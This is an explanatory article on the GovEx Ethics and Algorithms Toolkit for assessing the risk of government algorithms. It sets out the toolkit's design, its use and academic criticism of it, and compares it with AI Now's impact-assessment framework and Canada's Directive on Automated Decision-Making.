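# The GovEx Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit: how it was received, and how it compares with other ways of holding public-sector algorithms to account

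## What is the GovEx toolkit, and what does it ask a city to do?

The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is a free guide that helps government staff work out how risky an algorithm is and what they can do about the risk. The Center for Government Excellence (GovEx), a centre at Johns Hopkins University that helps governments use data, released it in September 2018 with three partners: DataSF, the data office of the City and County of San Francisco; the Civic Analytics Network, a Harvard-based group of people who work with city data; and Data Community DC, an association of data professionals in Washington. The toolkit is a checklist-style tool that guides ethical review through a fixed set of questions and worksheets. No law or binding policy requires an agency to use it.

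The toolkit covers automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or cases, or helps officials make them. Governments have long used computers for counting tasks such as payroll. Using data to deliver services is newer, as the data scientist Rayid Ghani explained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cities are using data to make decisions more than ever* (2018). New York has about a million properties and a limited staff, so officials use building traits and records of past fires to choose which buildings to inspect for fire risk. Chicago officials use data to find the children most at risk of lead poisoning.

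Residents often learned about such systems only when a decision went against them. MuckRock's *The Algorithms Among Us* describes drivers in suburban Virginia who faced $40 rush-hour tolls under a new surge-pricing system, and Boston parents who were furious about an abrupt change to school timetables.

### The worries behind it

Andrew Nicklin, then GovEx's director of data practices, told the Inquirer that a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, spurred him to work on the toolkit. ProPublica examined software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Using data from one Florida county, it found that the software wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, added that white defendants were more often wrongly labelled "low risk", so both kinds of error favoured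 them.

The accuracy of risk scores was also in doubt. In 2018 researchers at Dartmouth College found that one score, COMPAS, predicted reoffending about as well as an online poll of the general public. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government, reported that COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time, and that the researchers could match it using only a person's age and number of prior convictions. Its article still rejected a return to the unaided instincts of police officers and caseworkers. The toolkit, which the Inquirer says Data-Smart helped make, starts from much the same position.

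City staff were poorly equipped to catch these problems. Moore observed in *Algorithmic Transparency and Vendor Accountability*, a review for the US Agency for Global Media, that vendors can oversell algorithmic systems because procurement officers often lack the expertise to evaluate them. In New York City, an 18-member task force began looking for a solution in the spring of 2018, but its recommendations were not due until December 2019.

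### Why the makers chose risk management

The project grew out of a small workshop in San Francisco in February 2018, according to *Our Algorithms are Biased* (McKinney, 2019). Miriam McKinney, a data analyst at GovEx, built the toolkit with Nicklin and three others: Joy Bonaguro, formerly San Francisco's chief data officer; Dave Anderson of Data Community DC; and Jane Wiseman of Harvard's Ash Center. In *Ethics and Algorithms*, a GovEx podcast episode, Bonaguro and McKinney talk about gathering feedback from stakeholders. McKinney says the first version was a long, clunky formal document, which the team cut down into a colour-coded tool. In September 2018 they presented a beta version at Bloomberg's Data for Good Exchange conference, where several local governments tried it on their own systems.

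beSpacific's *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit* reprints the makers' explanation from the toolkit's website. They had seen plenty of calls to arms and policy papers, one of them from DataSF, but nothing that gave a practitioner a repeatable process. Risk management was an approach that governments already knew. Staff identify what could go wrong and estimate how serious it is. They then choose a mitigation, which is a step taken to reduce a risk that an assessment has found. Bonaguro, in a statement in Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased*, presented the result as something officials could use at once, "without complicated policy or overhead".

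The makers also published their assumptions, which explain much of the design. They assumed that algorithm use in government is inevitable, that one group usually collects data for one purpose and another later analyses it for a different one, and that all people, data and algorithms have bias. Nicklin told the Inquirer that people are biased, so the data they produce are biased, and so are the algorithms they build.

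Assuming that every algorithm is biased is a practical place to start. A data analyst does not have to defend a model as neutral, and a manager can raise the subject without accusing anyone of prejudice. But asking whether an algorithm is biased is no longer useful, since the answer is always yes. Staff instead need a way to tell small problems from large ones, which the toolkit's levels of risk are meant to provide.

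The toolkit's assumption that algorithms are inevitable is more contestable. This assumption makes it hard to argue, within the toolkit's process, that a city should never score families for the risk of child abuse, however good the model. Nicklin did tell Route Fifty that the corrective action might be to drop a project because it is too risky. But staff reach that decision through a risk assessment, which does not easily accommodate a categorical objection.

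The toolkit's makers had modest stated goals: to get people talking, to have them evaluate risk as a team, and to prompt them to plan mitigations early. Some press coverage suggested the toolkit could do more. Government Technology's *Anti-Bias Toolkit Offers Government a Closer Look at Automated Decision-Making* opens with the prospect of a guarantee that automated decisions are free of bias. The makers' own assumptions rule out such a guarantee, and later in the same article Nicklin calls the toolkit "a place to start a conversation".

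### The documents, in order

The toolkit has five documents. Moore's review carries a description of each, in wording that is plainly the makers' own.

The toolkit opens with an overview that defines terms such as "black box" (a system whose workings an outsider cannot see), describes the main types of machine learning, and gives a few real-life scenarios in which a government might apply the toolkit. McKinney wanted to bridge the gap between data scientists and ordinary government staff, and Nicklin said the team was not writing for data science experts. Complete beginners may still struggle. The OECD, which lists the toolkit in a catalogue of resources for public servants, notes that the toolkit's publishers assume users understand their own data and the basics of algorithms.

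Part 1, "Assess Algorithm Risk", is the core of the toolkit. Its makers count six major steps in it, each in effect a question about the algorithm, and many of the steps have several components. Route Fifty reported seven categories of risk, which need not conflict with the makers' count, because a step with several components could yield more than one category. Neither Moore nor Route Fifty lists all the names, but press reports from the launch cover much of what staff have to find out.

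Route Fifty's *Is that algorithm safe to use?* mentions toolkit questions about how many people an algorithm will affect, and how and when its data was collected. The toolkit describes low, medium and high risk for historical data, so that staff can match their own records to a level. Nicklin's example of high risk was an old dataset that has survived several cultural and organisational changes. An algorithm that depends on it could be at "high risk of historical bias".

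Other questions concern control. Under the heading of accountability risk, staff establish who or what makes the decisions and how, whether anyone can explain them, and whether a review process exists. Nicklin gave Route Fifty several rules of thumb:

- An algorithm that decides automatically carries much more risk than one that only presents information.
- Algorithms without machine learning are much easier to explain than complex ones whose implications even their designers do not fully grasp.
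- Code that nobody outside the vendor can open adds risk, because an auditor may need to reproduce the conditions that led to a result.

The team combines its answers in stages, following instructions in each step for summarising its components. A separate worksheet records the responses and shows how they add up to overall risk values. The makers refer to values in the plural, and to learning how concerned to be about "various aspects" of an algorithm, which suggests a profile of stronger and weaker points more than a single grade. Such a profile suits the way Part 2 works. The makers also warn users not to expect to finish in a few hours. A team will almost certainly need help from data analysts, IT staff, other stakeholders or the vendor, and some steps will prompt long discussions, which are part of the purpose given the makers' goals.

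In Part 2, "Manage Algorithm Risk", staff turn the profile from Part 1 into a plan by looking up techniques for the particular concerns they identified. The measures Nicklin mentioned range from a programme to monitor performance, through a large-scale review board, to abandoning the project. The makers consider some of the more demanding recommendations better suited to large programmes, such as those that support the social safety net, and warn that users may need executive and political backing. A junior analyst who can complete Part 1 with a few colleagues may therefore lack the authority to carry out what Part 2 recommends.

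One academic paper, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), compared 16 frameworks and entered "no" for the toolkit in the column on mitigation. That is hard to reconcile with this half of the toolkit, whose whole purpose is to match mitigations to risks. The paper may have assessed only Part 1 and its worksheet, which on their own would justify a "no".

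The appendices are optional. One contains more detailed questions about data, and the other gives further background on bias and how easily it arises.

### An invented example: ranking buildings for fire inspection

Suppose a city's fire department oversees 40,000 buildings and has enough inspectors to visit 4,000 a year. A vendor offers a model that ranks every building by fire risk, using thirty years of fire reports and inspection records. The city, vendor and figures are invented, though the example is based on a real practice.

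The team begins with the people affected. Owners of high-ranked buildings will receive visits and possibly fines. Tenants of low-ranked buildings matter at least as much, because if the ranking is wrong, they could be left in a dangerous building that no inspector enters for years. These tenants far outnumber the owners and will never know that a model was involved.

The data come next. Inspectors wrote their reports to close individual cases, not to train a model, which is the mismatch the toolkit's makers assumed. If inspectors mostly went where residents complained, there will be many reports from neighbourhoods where people complain readily and few from those where tenants fear their landlords. A model could treat the lack of reports as a sign of safety. Over the thirty years, the department has also merged two districts and rewritten its inspection rules twice. The records fit Nicklin's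 description of data at high risk of historical bias.

The control risk depends largely on choices the city has not yet made. It is lower if a captain uses the ranking as advice when drawing up the week's visits than if scheduling software sends out crews automatically. The captain could explain a simple points formula (so many points for age, so many for a missing sprinkler system) to an angry owner, but the vendor's product uses machine learning and the vendor keeps the code secret, both of which raise the risk. The team also notes that the department has no procedure for an owner or tenant who thinks a ranking is wrong.

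The worksheet would then convert these answers into overall risk values. This example assigns none, since invented scores would not show how the real scales work. Even without scores, the team can use its answers before signing a contract to demand access to the code and insist that a captain has the final word.

In Part 2 the team looks for suitable mitigations. The obvious one is performance monitoring, which here might mean sending inspectors each month to a random sample of low-ranked buildings to check whether the model misses hazards. A review board might be too much for one department's inspection list, unless the city already has something similar. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for instance, has a board of staff and residents that recommends policies for its open data. If the vendor refuses to open the code and the old records can't be fixed, the team can recommend that the city not buy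 the model.

### What the design leaves out

The fire department does not have to do any of this, because GovEx is a university centre and cannot bind a city. A department may skip the toolkit, start it and stop, or rate its own project generously, without having to explain itself to anyone. Departments have this freedom because the toolkit comes without complicated policy, which Bonaguro presented as a selling point.

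A government can require its departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of whom an automated decision system may affect and how, normally done before anyone uses the system. The toolkit covers similar ground but is voluntary. A government can also keep an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses with a description of each. A team that fills in the GovEx worksheet does not have to publish it, or even announce that the algorithm exists.

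Outside review is also optional. The makers encourage teams to bring in stakeholders, and a review board is among the possible mitigations, but a department can finish both parts without showing them to anyone beyond its own staff and the vendor. The people affected by the algorithm have no formal role either. Xia and colleagues checked the 16 frameworks against eight principles from Australia's AI ethics guidelines and matched the toolkit to seven of them, including fairness, privacy and accountability, but not to contestability, the ability of people to challenge a decision that affects them. The fire department in the example could therefore find a high risk of historical bias, buy the model anyway, and not tell the tenants at the bottom of the list.

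## How have cities and researchers used, cited and criticised it?

The best-documented use of the toolkit took place over one weekend in September 2018, at Bloomberg's Data for Good Exchange. New York City tried it on the automation behind its teacher evaluations, according to Route Fifty. Other local governments tried it on their algorithms for judging whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect.

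These were hard cases to start with. Government Technology described the worry that a teacher who has always scored well on evaluations will suddenly score lower when an automated system does the checking. In child welfare, a wrong score may leave a child in danger or send investigators to a family that has done nothing wrong. Route Fifty did not name the other governments, and it did not report the risk values the teams reached or whether any city changed a system afterwards.

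The setting also limited the trials. Part 1 takes more than a few hours, so the teams probably worked through only some of its steps. That fairly tests whether the questions make sense to city staff, but it doesn't assess New York's teacher evaluations.

McKinney reported further use in February 2019. A large mid-Atlantic city, which McKinney would not name for privacy reasons, had held an internal meeting about the toolkit and planned to use it on two projects, one in housing and one in public health. Two other US cities had told the team they had "forked" the toolkit (made their own copies to adapt) and were using it to structure data science projects.

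This is the strongest evidence that anyone used the toolkit on real work. It comes from one of the toolkit's makers, and outsiders can't check it because all three cities are anonymous. The mid-Atlantic city had only a plan at that point. McKinney hoped to work through live projects with cities during 2019, and GovEx intended to build the toolkit into its training courses. No published account of how any of those projects turned out has been found.

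Some use of the toolkit would have left no public record. Its makers ran workshops to publicise it, and GovEx invited anyone who needed help with it to write in, so GovEx may know of users it has never named.

San Francisco is the obvious place to look for lasting adoption because its data office, DataSF, helped make the toolkit. DataSF says an intern, Charlie Moffett, did the foundation research in the summer of 2017, some months before the workshop where McKinney says the project began. But there is no known record of the city using the finished version to assess one of its own algorithms, or of any city writing the toolkit into policy.

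Press coverage adds little. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the toolkit in December 2018 without naming a city that used it, and the Philadelphia officials in the article had learned from other sources. Mark Wheeler, the city's chief information officer, said a seminar talk by the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich had been "eye-opening" and helped shape the job listing for the next chief data officer. The police department had tested a program that suggested where to put patrol vehicles, but officials saw no results. Cities were evidently rethinking their algorithms without the toolkit, so it would be hard to credit it with much of what they did after 2018, even if more were known about who used it.

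### An empty entry in a catalogue

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the toolkit twice. Its unit that studies public-sector innovation marks the toolkit as a resource that users may remix. The *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit* entry in a separate OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has a space for use cases, which was empty in May 2026, more than seven years after the toolkit's release.

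Neither users nor the toolkit's makers had supplied the OECD's catalogue with an example of the toolkit in use, which would be surprising if many cities used it routinely. This does not prove that nobody used it. The OECD relies on users to send in their experiences, and an analyst who filled in the worksheet in 2019 had no particular reason to do so. A city working from its own adapted copy might not even think of itself as a GovEx user. The toolkit's listing is not a recommendation, since the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue.

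It is unclear whether GovEx has revised the toolkit or still recommends it. In early 2019 its makers meant to continue the work, and McKinney expected Mo Johnson, who led a data ethics project at the volunteer network Data for Democracy, to join the team. GovEx's better-known AI work since then has been different from the toolkit. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, GovEx worked with Bloomberg Philanthropies to set up City AI Connect, a platform where local officials ask questions and share examples of generative AI, according to GovEx's 2023 annual report. Mai-Ling Garcia, the centre's director of emerging technology and AI, also co-wrote *Making AI Work for the Public* (Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia, 2025).

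By then officials also had questions about generative AI. GovEx recalls that few cities had guidelines for it early on, and that local leaders were unsure whether to experiment with it at all. A worksheet that takes a team through one algorithm and its data would have been of limited help with those questions.

### What a Seattle team took from the toolkit

The clearest case of researchers building on the toolkit is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which a University of Washington team made in 2019 to help people find out what the algorithms in their city do. The university's data science centre, the UW eScience Institute, records that the team took ideas for questions and concepts from several existing toolkits, including GovEx's. Some of GovEx's thinking may therefore have gone into a tool for a different audience.

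In 2017 Seattle passed an ordinance that requires the city to publish a master list of its surveillance technologies, along with reports on their impact. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Seattle project began with a finding from the team's earlier study of the ordinance. The staff responsible for carrying it out were thinking about data collection and privacy, and did not consider any of their surveillance technologies to be algorithmic, although several used machine learning to recognise faces or read printed characters.

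Staff will use the GovEx toolkit only if they already believe they have an algorithm to assess. This is a serious problem for any self-assessment, arguably worse than a badly worded question. The toolkit's overview might correct staff who wrongly think they have none, but only if someone opens it. Seattle is only one city, but its ordinance was among the first and strongest of its kind, so its staff had more reason than most to look closely at the systems they owned.

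In its UW eScience Institute project plan, the team still intended government employees to be users, alongside advocacy groups. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, a civil rights organisation, persuaded the team to concentrate on community members. This change of audience also led the team to replace its planned checklist with a questionnaire that activists could put to officials. Activists who knew little about government technology could hardly have used a checklist to evaluate a system, because they would not have had the answers.

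Length also mattered. In the UW eScience Institute's *Team develops 'Algorithmic Equity Toolkit' at Data Science for Social Good program*, a team member with experience of non-profit organisations explained that a meeting already takes up a large part of their time, so the tool had to be "quick and easy to use". GovEx made the opposite choice, treating long discussions as part of the purpose. Volunteers usually cannot spend several afternoons on a worksheet, as paid staff may be able to.

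The Seattle team also concluded that many of the toolkits it consulted suited technical audiences. It did not single out GovEx's, which Nicklin said was not written for data science experts. But GovEx did write for government staff with some grounding in data and an analyst to call on, and a community organiser in Seattle has neither. The team had the same difficulty with its own drafts, because data scientists wanted full and correct accounts of concepts such as clustering and classification, which easily overwhelmed community members. Nicklin's claim therefore holds up for government staff who can ask an analyst for help, but much less well for members of the public.

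The change of user also broadened the range of questions. The Seattle questionnaire covers both technical failures, such as false positives, and the discrimination that a system may cause when it works as intended. Katell and colleagues wanted people to be able to ask whether facial recognition has any place in a democratic society, even if it were perfectly accurate. A department that has already chosen a product is unlikely to ask that question.

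A second possible line of influence is weaker. Actionable Intelligence for Social Policy (AISP), a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *A Toolkit for Centering Racial Equity Throughout Data Integration* in 2020, and Sheila Dugan of GovEx sat on its workgroup. Her membership connects the two organisations, but it is not a citation. AISP discourages agencies from using predictive algorithms before they have settled who is responsible for them and whether anyone can explain and audit them. These concerns are close to GovEx's, but AISP credits them to 2017 principles by Nicholas Diakopoulos and colleagues. It recommends the British government's Data Ethics Workbook for assessing current practice.

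AISP's guide is also a useful comparison because it too is voluntary but has a much fuller public record. The second edition, *A Toolkit for Centering Racial Equity Throughout Data Integration* (2025), incorporates feedback from hundreds of practitioners, and its authors attribute every change to users. They also removed several contributors' names and made some examples anonymous, to protect people who might be at risk under the new US administration if they were associated with racial equity work. People can therefore stay silent about a tool for reasons other than not using it, as in McKinney's mid-Atlantic city.

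### Wong, Madaio and Merrill's criticism

The fullest academic criticism of the toolkit comes from a broader study, Wong, Madaio and Merrill's *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023). It examines the assumptions in AI ethics toolkits about who does the work of ethics, what that work consists of, and how it is supposed to change anything. In May and June 2021 the researchers collected toolkits from recent research papers and from Google searches that a practitioner might make, such as "AI ethics toolkit". They found 57 and kept 27, including GovEx's. Each researcher then read a third of the 27 closely, and together they grouped passages into themes.

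Toolkits had to show some sign of use to be included, and seven candidates failed this test. The authors could not verify adoption, so they relied on proxies: whether practitioners had listed a toolkit among their own resources, how high it ranked in searches and, for open-source code, whether a community was contributing to it. One author, who worked at Microsoft, also knew something about what industry teams used. GovEx's toolkit consists of a guide and worksheets, so the proxy for code does not apply. Its place among the 27 shows that a practitioner looking for help in 2021 could easily find it, but gives little evidence of whether any city had filled it in.

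Wong and colleagues distinguish toolkits whose makers write about harm to people from those whose makers write about risk to the organisation that builds or buys a system. They put GovEx's toolkit in the second group because its makers describe it as a risk management framework for governments. They argue that writing about harm draws attention to the people affected, and often to past injustices, while writing about risk encourages an organisation to consider what might go wrong for itself and prepare for it.

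This criticism of GovEx's toolkit is only partly fair. Its makers also wrote, in a passage the Inquirer quoted, that algorithms can "reinforce structural discrimination", and several of their questions, such as how many people an algorithm will affect, are plainly about residents. The criticism is stronger as a warning about how a department might use the worksheet, because managers who think of risk mainly as lawsuits and bad headlines could answer every question with those in mind.

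Wong and colleagues credit the toolkit as one of the few that mention power at all. Its first mitigation is community engagement on equal terms that is "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware". (The paper labels the quotation with the code for a different toolkit, apparently by mistake, since the surrounding text names GovEx's.) Their sharpest criticism is that they found no strategy for becoming aware of power or taking account of it, and no indication of who should do so.

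The invented case of the fire department that ranks buildings for inspection illustrates the gap. The department could invite a tenants' association to a meeting and consider the mitigation done. It would still control the data, the contract and the final decision, and the tenants might fear that complaining would anger their landlords. Practical guidance would cover matters such as who sets the agenda, whether tenants can speak anonymously, and what the department must do if they object.

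GovEx hopes to get a team talking, on the theory that conversation leads to better decisions. Wong and colleagues also argue that this works if city staff can reach agreement, but that someone who disagrees with the rest of the team may feel pressure to keep quiet. Few of the 27 toolkits offer that person any support. They suggest exercises that map who holds power in an organisation, and collective action by staff so that people don't have to object alone.

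Some of their general findings apply less well to GovEx's toolkit. They found that most of the 27 toolkits treat ethics as technical work for developers and data scientists, but 16 came from technology companies, and GovEx's was one of only three whose intended users included policymakers or government leaders. The authors acknowledge the imbalance and call for research on toolkits made for policymakers and communities. They also don't want people to abandon toolkits altogether.

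### The argument over voluntary checklists

Much of this criticism would apply to almost any voluntary, checklist-style tool. Staff can treat a set list of questions as a form to complete, and stop thinking once they have completed it. Wong and colleagues call the underlying belief "solutionism", the idea that the right tool or process can solve an ethical problem. A department that has completed a worksheet may think its algorithm needs no further attention, even if the worksheet recorded a high risk.

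Self-assessment makes this worse, because the people who rate the project usually want it to go ahead. They may also know too little to rate it, as the Seattle study showed, so even honest ratings can be wrong. And because the tool is voluntary, a team faces no consequences for ignoring its findings.

The case for checklists starts from how hard it is to speak up at work. Madaio had studied this earlier with three other colleagues, in a 2020 paper on designing fairness checklists. As Wong and colleagues summarise it, pressure to ship products quickly discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical concerns. A checklist can make those concerns easier to raise. A junior analyst who asks whether thirty-year-old inspection records are biased may seem to be obstructing a project, but not if the question is printed on a worksheet that the whole team is filling in. Using the form on every project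 also makes the question routine, so that asking it no longer depends on somebody being brave.

There is a little evidence that GovEx's toolkit can work in this way. At the mid-Atlantic city's meeting, McKinney noticed how curious people were and how the toolkit led them to new topics of conversation. McKinney is not a neutral observer, and a lively meeting doesn't show that any decision changed, but the toolkit's makers had promised conversation.

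However, a manager in a hurry can drop a voluntary worksheet, and the analyst then loses both the reason for asking and the protection it gave. The argument for checklists therefore applies mostly to those that an organisation has committed itself to using. A department head could make that commitment without any new law by refusing to approve a project until the team has discussed its worksheet.

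Recent work on local government suggests that many of the underlying problems remain. The National League of Cities (NLC, 2026) warned that cities without the internal capacity, governance frameworks and procurement processes to support AI risk relying more on vendors and having little oversight of how the tools affect residents. A better worksheet would not give these cities the staff they lack. NLC's response is a forum of mayors, council members and senior technology staff that meets quarterly to evaluate AI tools and produce practical guidance. Like the toolkit, the forum is voluntary, but regular meetings with colleagues from other cities give officials a reason to return to the subject, which a downloaded document does not.

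*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, a 2025 workshop proposal, notes that participatory methods for AI need a more robust formulation and face higher standards in the public sector than in the private one. GovEx's failure to explain "power-aware" engagement in 2018 seems more forgivable given that specialists were still working out the methods seven years later.

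Cities have meanwhile begun to write their own rules. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* presents a 2025 review of public policy documents from 21 cities and counties, and argues that local governments should put safeguards around their use of AI because their services so directly affect people's health and safety. These documents record what governments have told their staff to do, but only someone inside the department could say whether an analyst there has ever stopped a bad project by pointing to a form.

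## How does it compare with AI Now's framework and Canada's directive?

In April 2018, five months before GovEx released its toolkit, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, proposed an assessment that agencies could not complete in private. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, borrowed the idea from environmental law. American federal agencies have to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the environment, and AI Now wanted public bodies to evaluate automated decision systems in much the same way before committing to them. In October 2018 AI Now also published an Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit, which was written for advocates and has no connection with GovEx's toolkit.

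### What AI Now proposed

Under AI Now's framework, an agency would begin by publishing its own definition of "automated decision system", even if it believed it had none. Outsiders could then dispute the definition. This addresses a problem researchers later found in Seattle, where staff did not think any of their surveillance technologies were algorithmic. Reisman and colleagues warned that a very broad definition would force agencies to assess a spell-checker, while one limited to profiles of individuals would miss policing tools that score places.

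The agency would then disclose each system it had or planned, with its purpose, its reach and a timetable. It would assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explain how it planned to address them. It would do all this before deciding to use a system, however it had acquired the system. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract expire after journalists revealed it.

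Outside researchers would also get continuing access once the system was running, for example within six months of launch. They would often need training data or a record of past decisions more than source code, because some kinds of unfairness appear only across many cases. An explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that more than 80 per cent of the people stopped were black or Latino men. To allow this research, agencies would require vendors to give up trade secrecy over information such as the results of performance and bias tests.

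The public could comment on the agency's disclosures and, if that failed, challenge them before an oversight body or a court. They might argue that the agency had hidden a system or done a poor self-assessment. AI Now included this step because it feared that, without oversight, agencies would treat the assessment as a "checkbox". Agencies would also renew their assessments regularly, perhaps every two years, and invite comments again each time.

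AI Now's plan would be expensive. Reisman and colleagues admitted that outside auditing could become an unfunded burden on researchers and communities, and that in-house auditors might grow too close to the agencies they check. They suggested funding an independent oversight body similar to an inspector general's office. GovEx's toolkit requires little more than staff time from a department, an advantage for a small city.

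### New York never got past disclosure

New York was a natural place to try the framework, which used the city's purchasing process to show when an assessment should happen. A January 2018 city law had just set up the automated decision systems task force, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote the framework, became a member. The task force could recommend procedures but not impose them.

New York City never gave the members of its task force a full list of the systems its agencies used. They reported in November 2019 with fairly general recommendations, including a central structure to oversee such systems. The mayor created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, and AI Now published a critical "shadow report" the next month. A 2022 law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, but the city did not adopt AI Now's combination of public comment,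 access for researchers and a right to challenge.

This suggests that the framework would be hard to introduce, because AI Now had put disclosure near the start of the process, and the city would not provide it even to its own task force. It is poor evidence against the framework itself, because New York did not try it.

### What Canada requires

Canada made assessment compulsory, in a form closer to GovEx's. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) described the Canadian requirement as a checklist-style version of an algorithmic impact assessment. Canada's requirement therefore gives some idea of what happens when a government makes a questionnaire compulsory.

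The duty comes from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government manages itself. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It is a policy rather than an act of parliament, and it binds federal departments but not provinces or cities.

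Canada's directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025. It covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system is covered even if an official makes the final decision, as long as the official reads a score or summary it produced. The software doesn't have to use AI. A tool that filters job applicants' CVs is covered, but a program that calculates a fee from published prices is not.

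Before launching a covered system, the department must complete Canada's questionnaire, which places the system at one of four levels. The level determines many of the department's other duties:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None specified |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | System may decide alone | None specified |
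| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

The columns on final decisions and approval follow the directive's 2023 text. Under that text, a department did not have to notify people about a Level I system. From Level II up, it had to post a plain-language notice wherever it offered the service, and at Levels III and IV it also had to publish a description of the system. For Level I, the department only had to publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it had to explain the decision to anyone refused a benefit or service.

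At every level, departments must consult their lawyers early, test and monitor the system's results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. They must also publish the final assessment on the government's open data site, in English and French.

### How answers become a level

In May 2026, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions could add up to 169 points. Up to 55 of these came from questions about data, and up to 52 from questions about impact, such as effects on people's rights, health and income. The rest came from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

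The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

Suppose a benefits system scores 90 points for risk, which is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level III. The department has earned 61 mitigation points, or 79 per cent, so the system gets no deduction. One more point would bring the department to 80.5 per cent and cut the system's risk score to 76.5, which is 45 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the system could then refuse benefits without a human making the final decision.

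A department needs substantial safeguards to earn 62 points, so the deduction is not a simple loophole. The step is still hard to defend, since one extra point of mitigation can hardly make a human decision-maker unnecessary. The weights also allow some odd results. Only 10 of the 77 mitigation points concern consultation, so a department could score nothing there and still qualify for the deduction. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points for anything else would reach only 31 per cent, which is Level II, although a real system that serious would almost certainly score points elsewhere.

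The instructions for missing information are more worrying, because a department that does not know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option. This makes sense for mitigation, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm should earn no credit, but for risk it makes a system look safer when less is known about it. A team that does not know whether its old records are biased could get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem. The department must complete the questionnaire again shortly before launch, which gives it a chance to fill such gaps.

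### Who assesses, who sees the result, and what follows

| | GovEx's toolkit | AI Now's framework | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The department's own team | The agency, then outside researchers | The department, with expert review from Level II |
| Who sees the result | Whoever the team chooses | The public, before the agency commits itself | The public, before launch |
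| What follows from high risk | Suggested mitigations | Public comment and a possible legal challenge | Compulsory safeguards that increase with the level |

If the hypothetical fire department found that its building-ranking model was high-risk, it could complete every step of the toolkit and still buy the model without telling anyone. Rules like Canada's would require it to publish its assessment and, at Level III, to have a person make the final decision about which buildings to inspect. Under AI Now's framework, the tenants could object before the purchase and go to court if the department ignored them.

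Canada's timing is weaker than AI Now's. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, but it has to publish only the second version. By then it may have spent a great deal of money on the system. Canadians can challenge an individual decision through whatever appeals already exist, but the 2023 text gives them no separate way to challenge the assessment. For sensitive uses of AI, Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) recommends a public comment period and a duty for agencies to respond substantively. Both would bring Canada closer to what AI Now proposed.

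### What the duty has changed

The clearest benefit of Canada's directive is a public record. Anyone can read the immigration department's assessment, released in December 2022, of the tools it uses to help process applications for privately sponsored refugees. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) published one for its own staffing pilot, called Knockri. There is no comparable collection of completed GovEx worksheets.

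A mandatory assessment also gives a junior analyst who asks an awkward question more protection than a voluntary worksheet does, because a Canadian manager who drops the assessment breaks a government rule.

It is hard to establish how often managers do so anyway, because there is no reliable figure for the share of covered systems that have a published assessment. Comparing the published assessments with the federal list of AI systems would not provide one. The list includes tools outside the directive, such as an assistant that answers staff questions about travel claims, and the directive also covers software that uses no AI. The OECD notes that the government compiled its list partly from assessments and partly from other sources, including answers to parliamentary questions and information requests. The assessments alone were evidently not a complete record of the government's AI systems,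 though many of the systems without an assessment may never have needed one.

Canada's directive does not cover every federal system. The tax agency is exempt under its own founding law. The armed forces are also exempt, although the defence department is not. National security systems are outside the directive too, but officials advise departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them, so an old program can run for years without an assessment. For systems outside the scope, the Government of Canada suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily, much as a city can choose whether to follow the GovEx toolkit.

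### Reviews and amendments

The directive calls for a review every two years, and officials have been fairly open about its faults. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists problems with the directive's scope, explanations, peer review and timing of publication, among others. Federal employees were among those left out, because the directive did not then cover internal services such as hiring.

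The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the changes that followed in April 2023. The changes required departments to test the underlying model as well as the data for bias, and to publish expert reviews in full or in summary. Under the scope guide, the directive now covers decisions about federal employees. Existing systems had until April 2024 to meet several of the new requirements.

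The fourth review, which began consulting in late 2024, turned to increasing and verifying departments' compliance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The secretariat still needed a way to verify compliance more than four years after the deadline, which suggests that it had relied heavily on departments' good faith.

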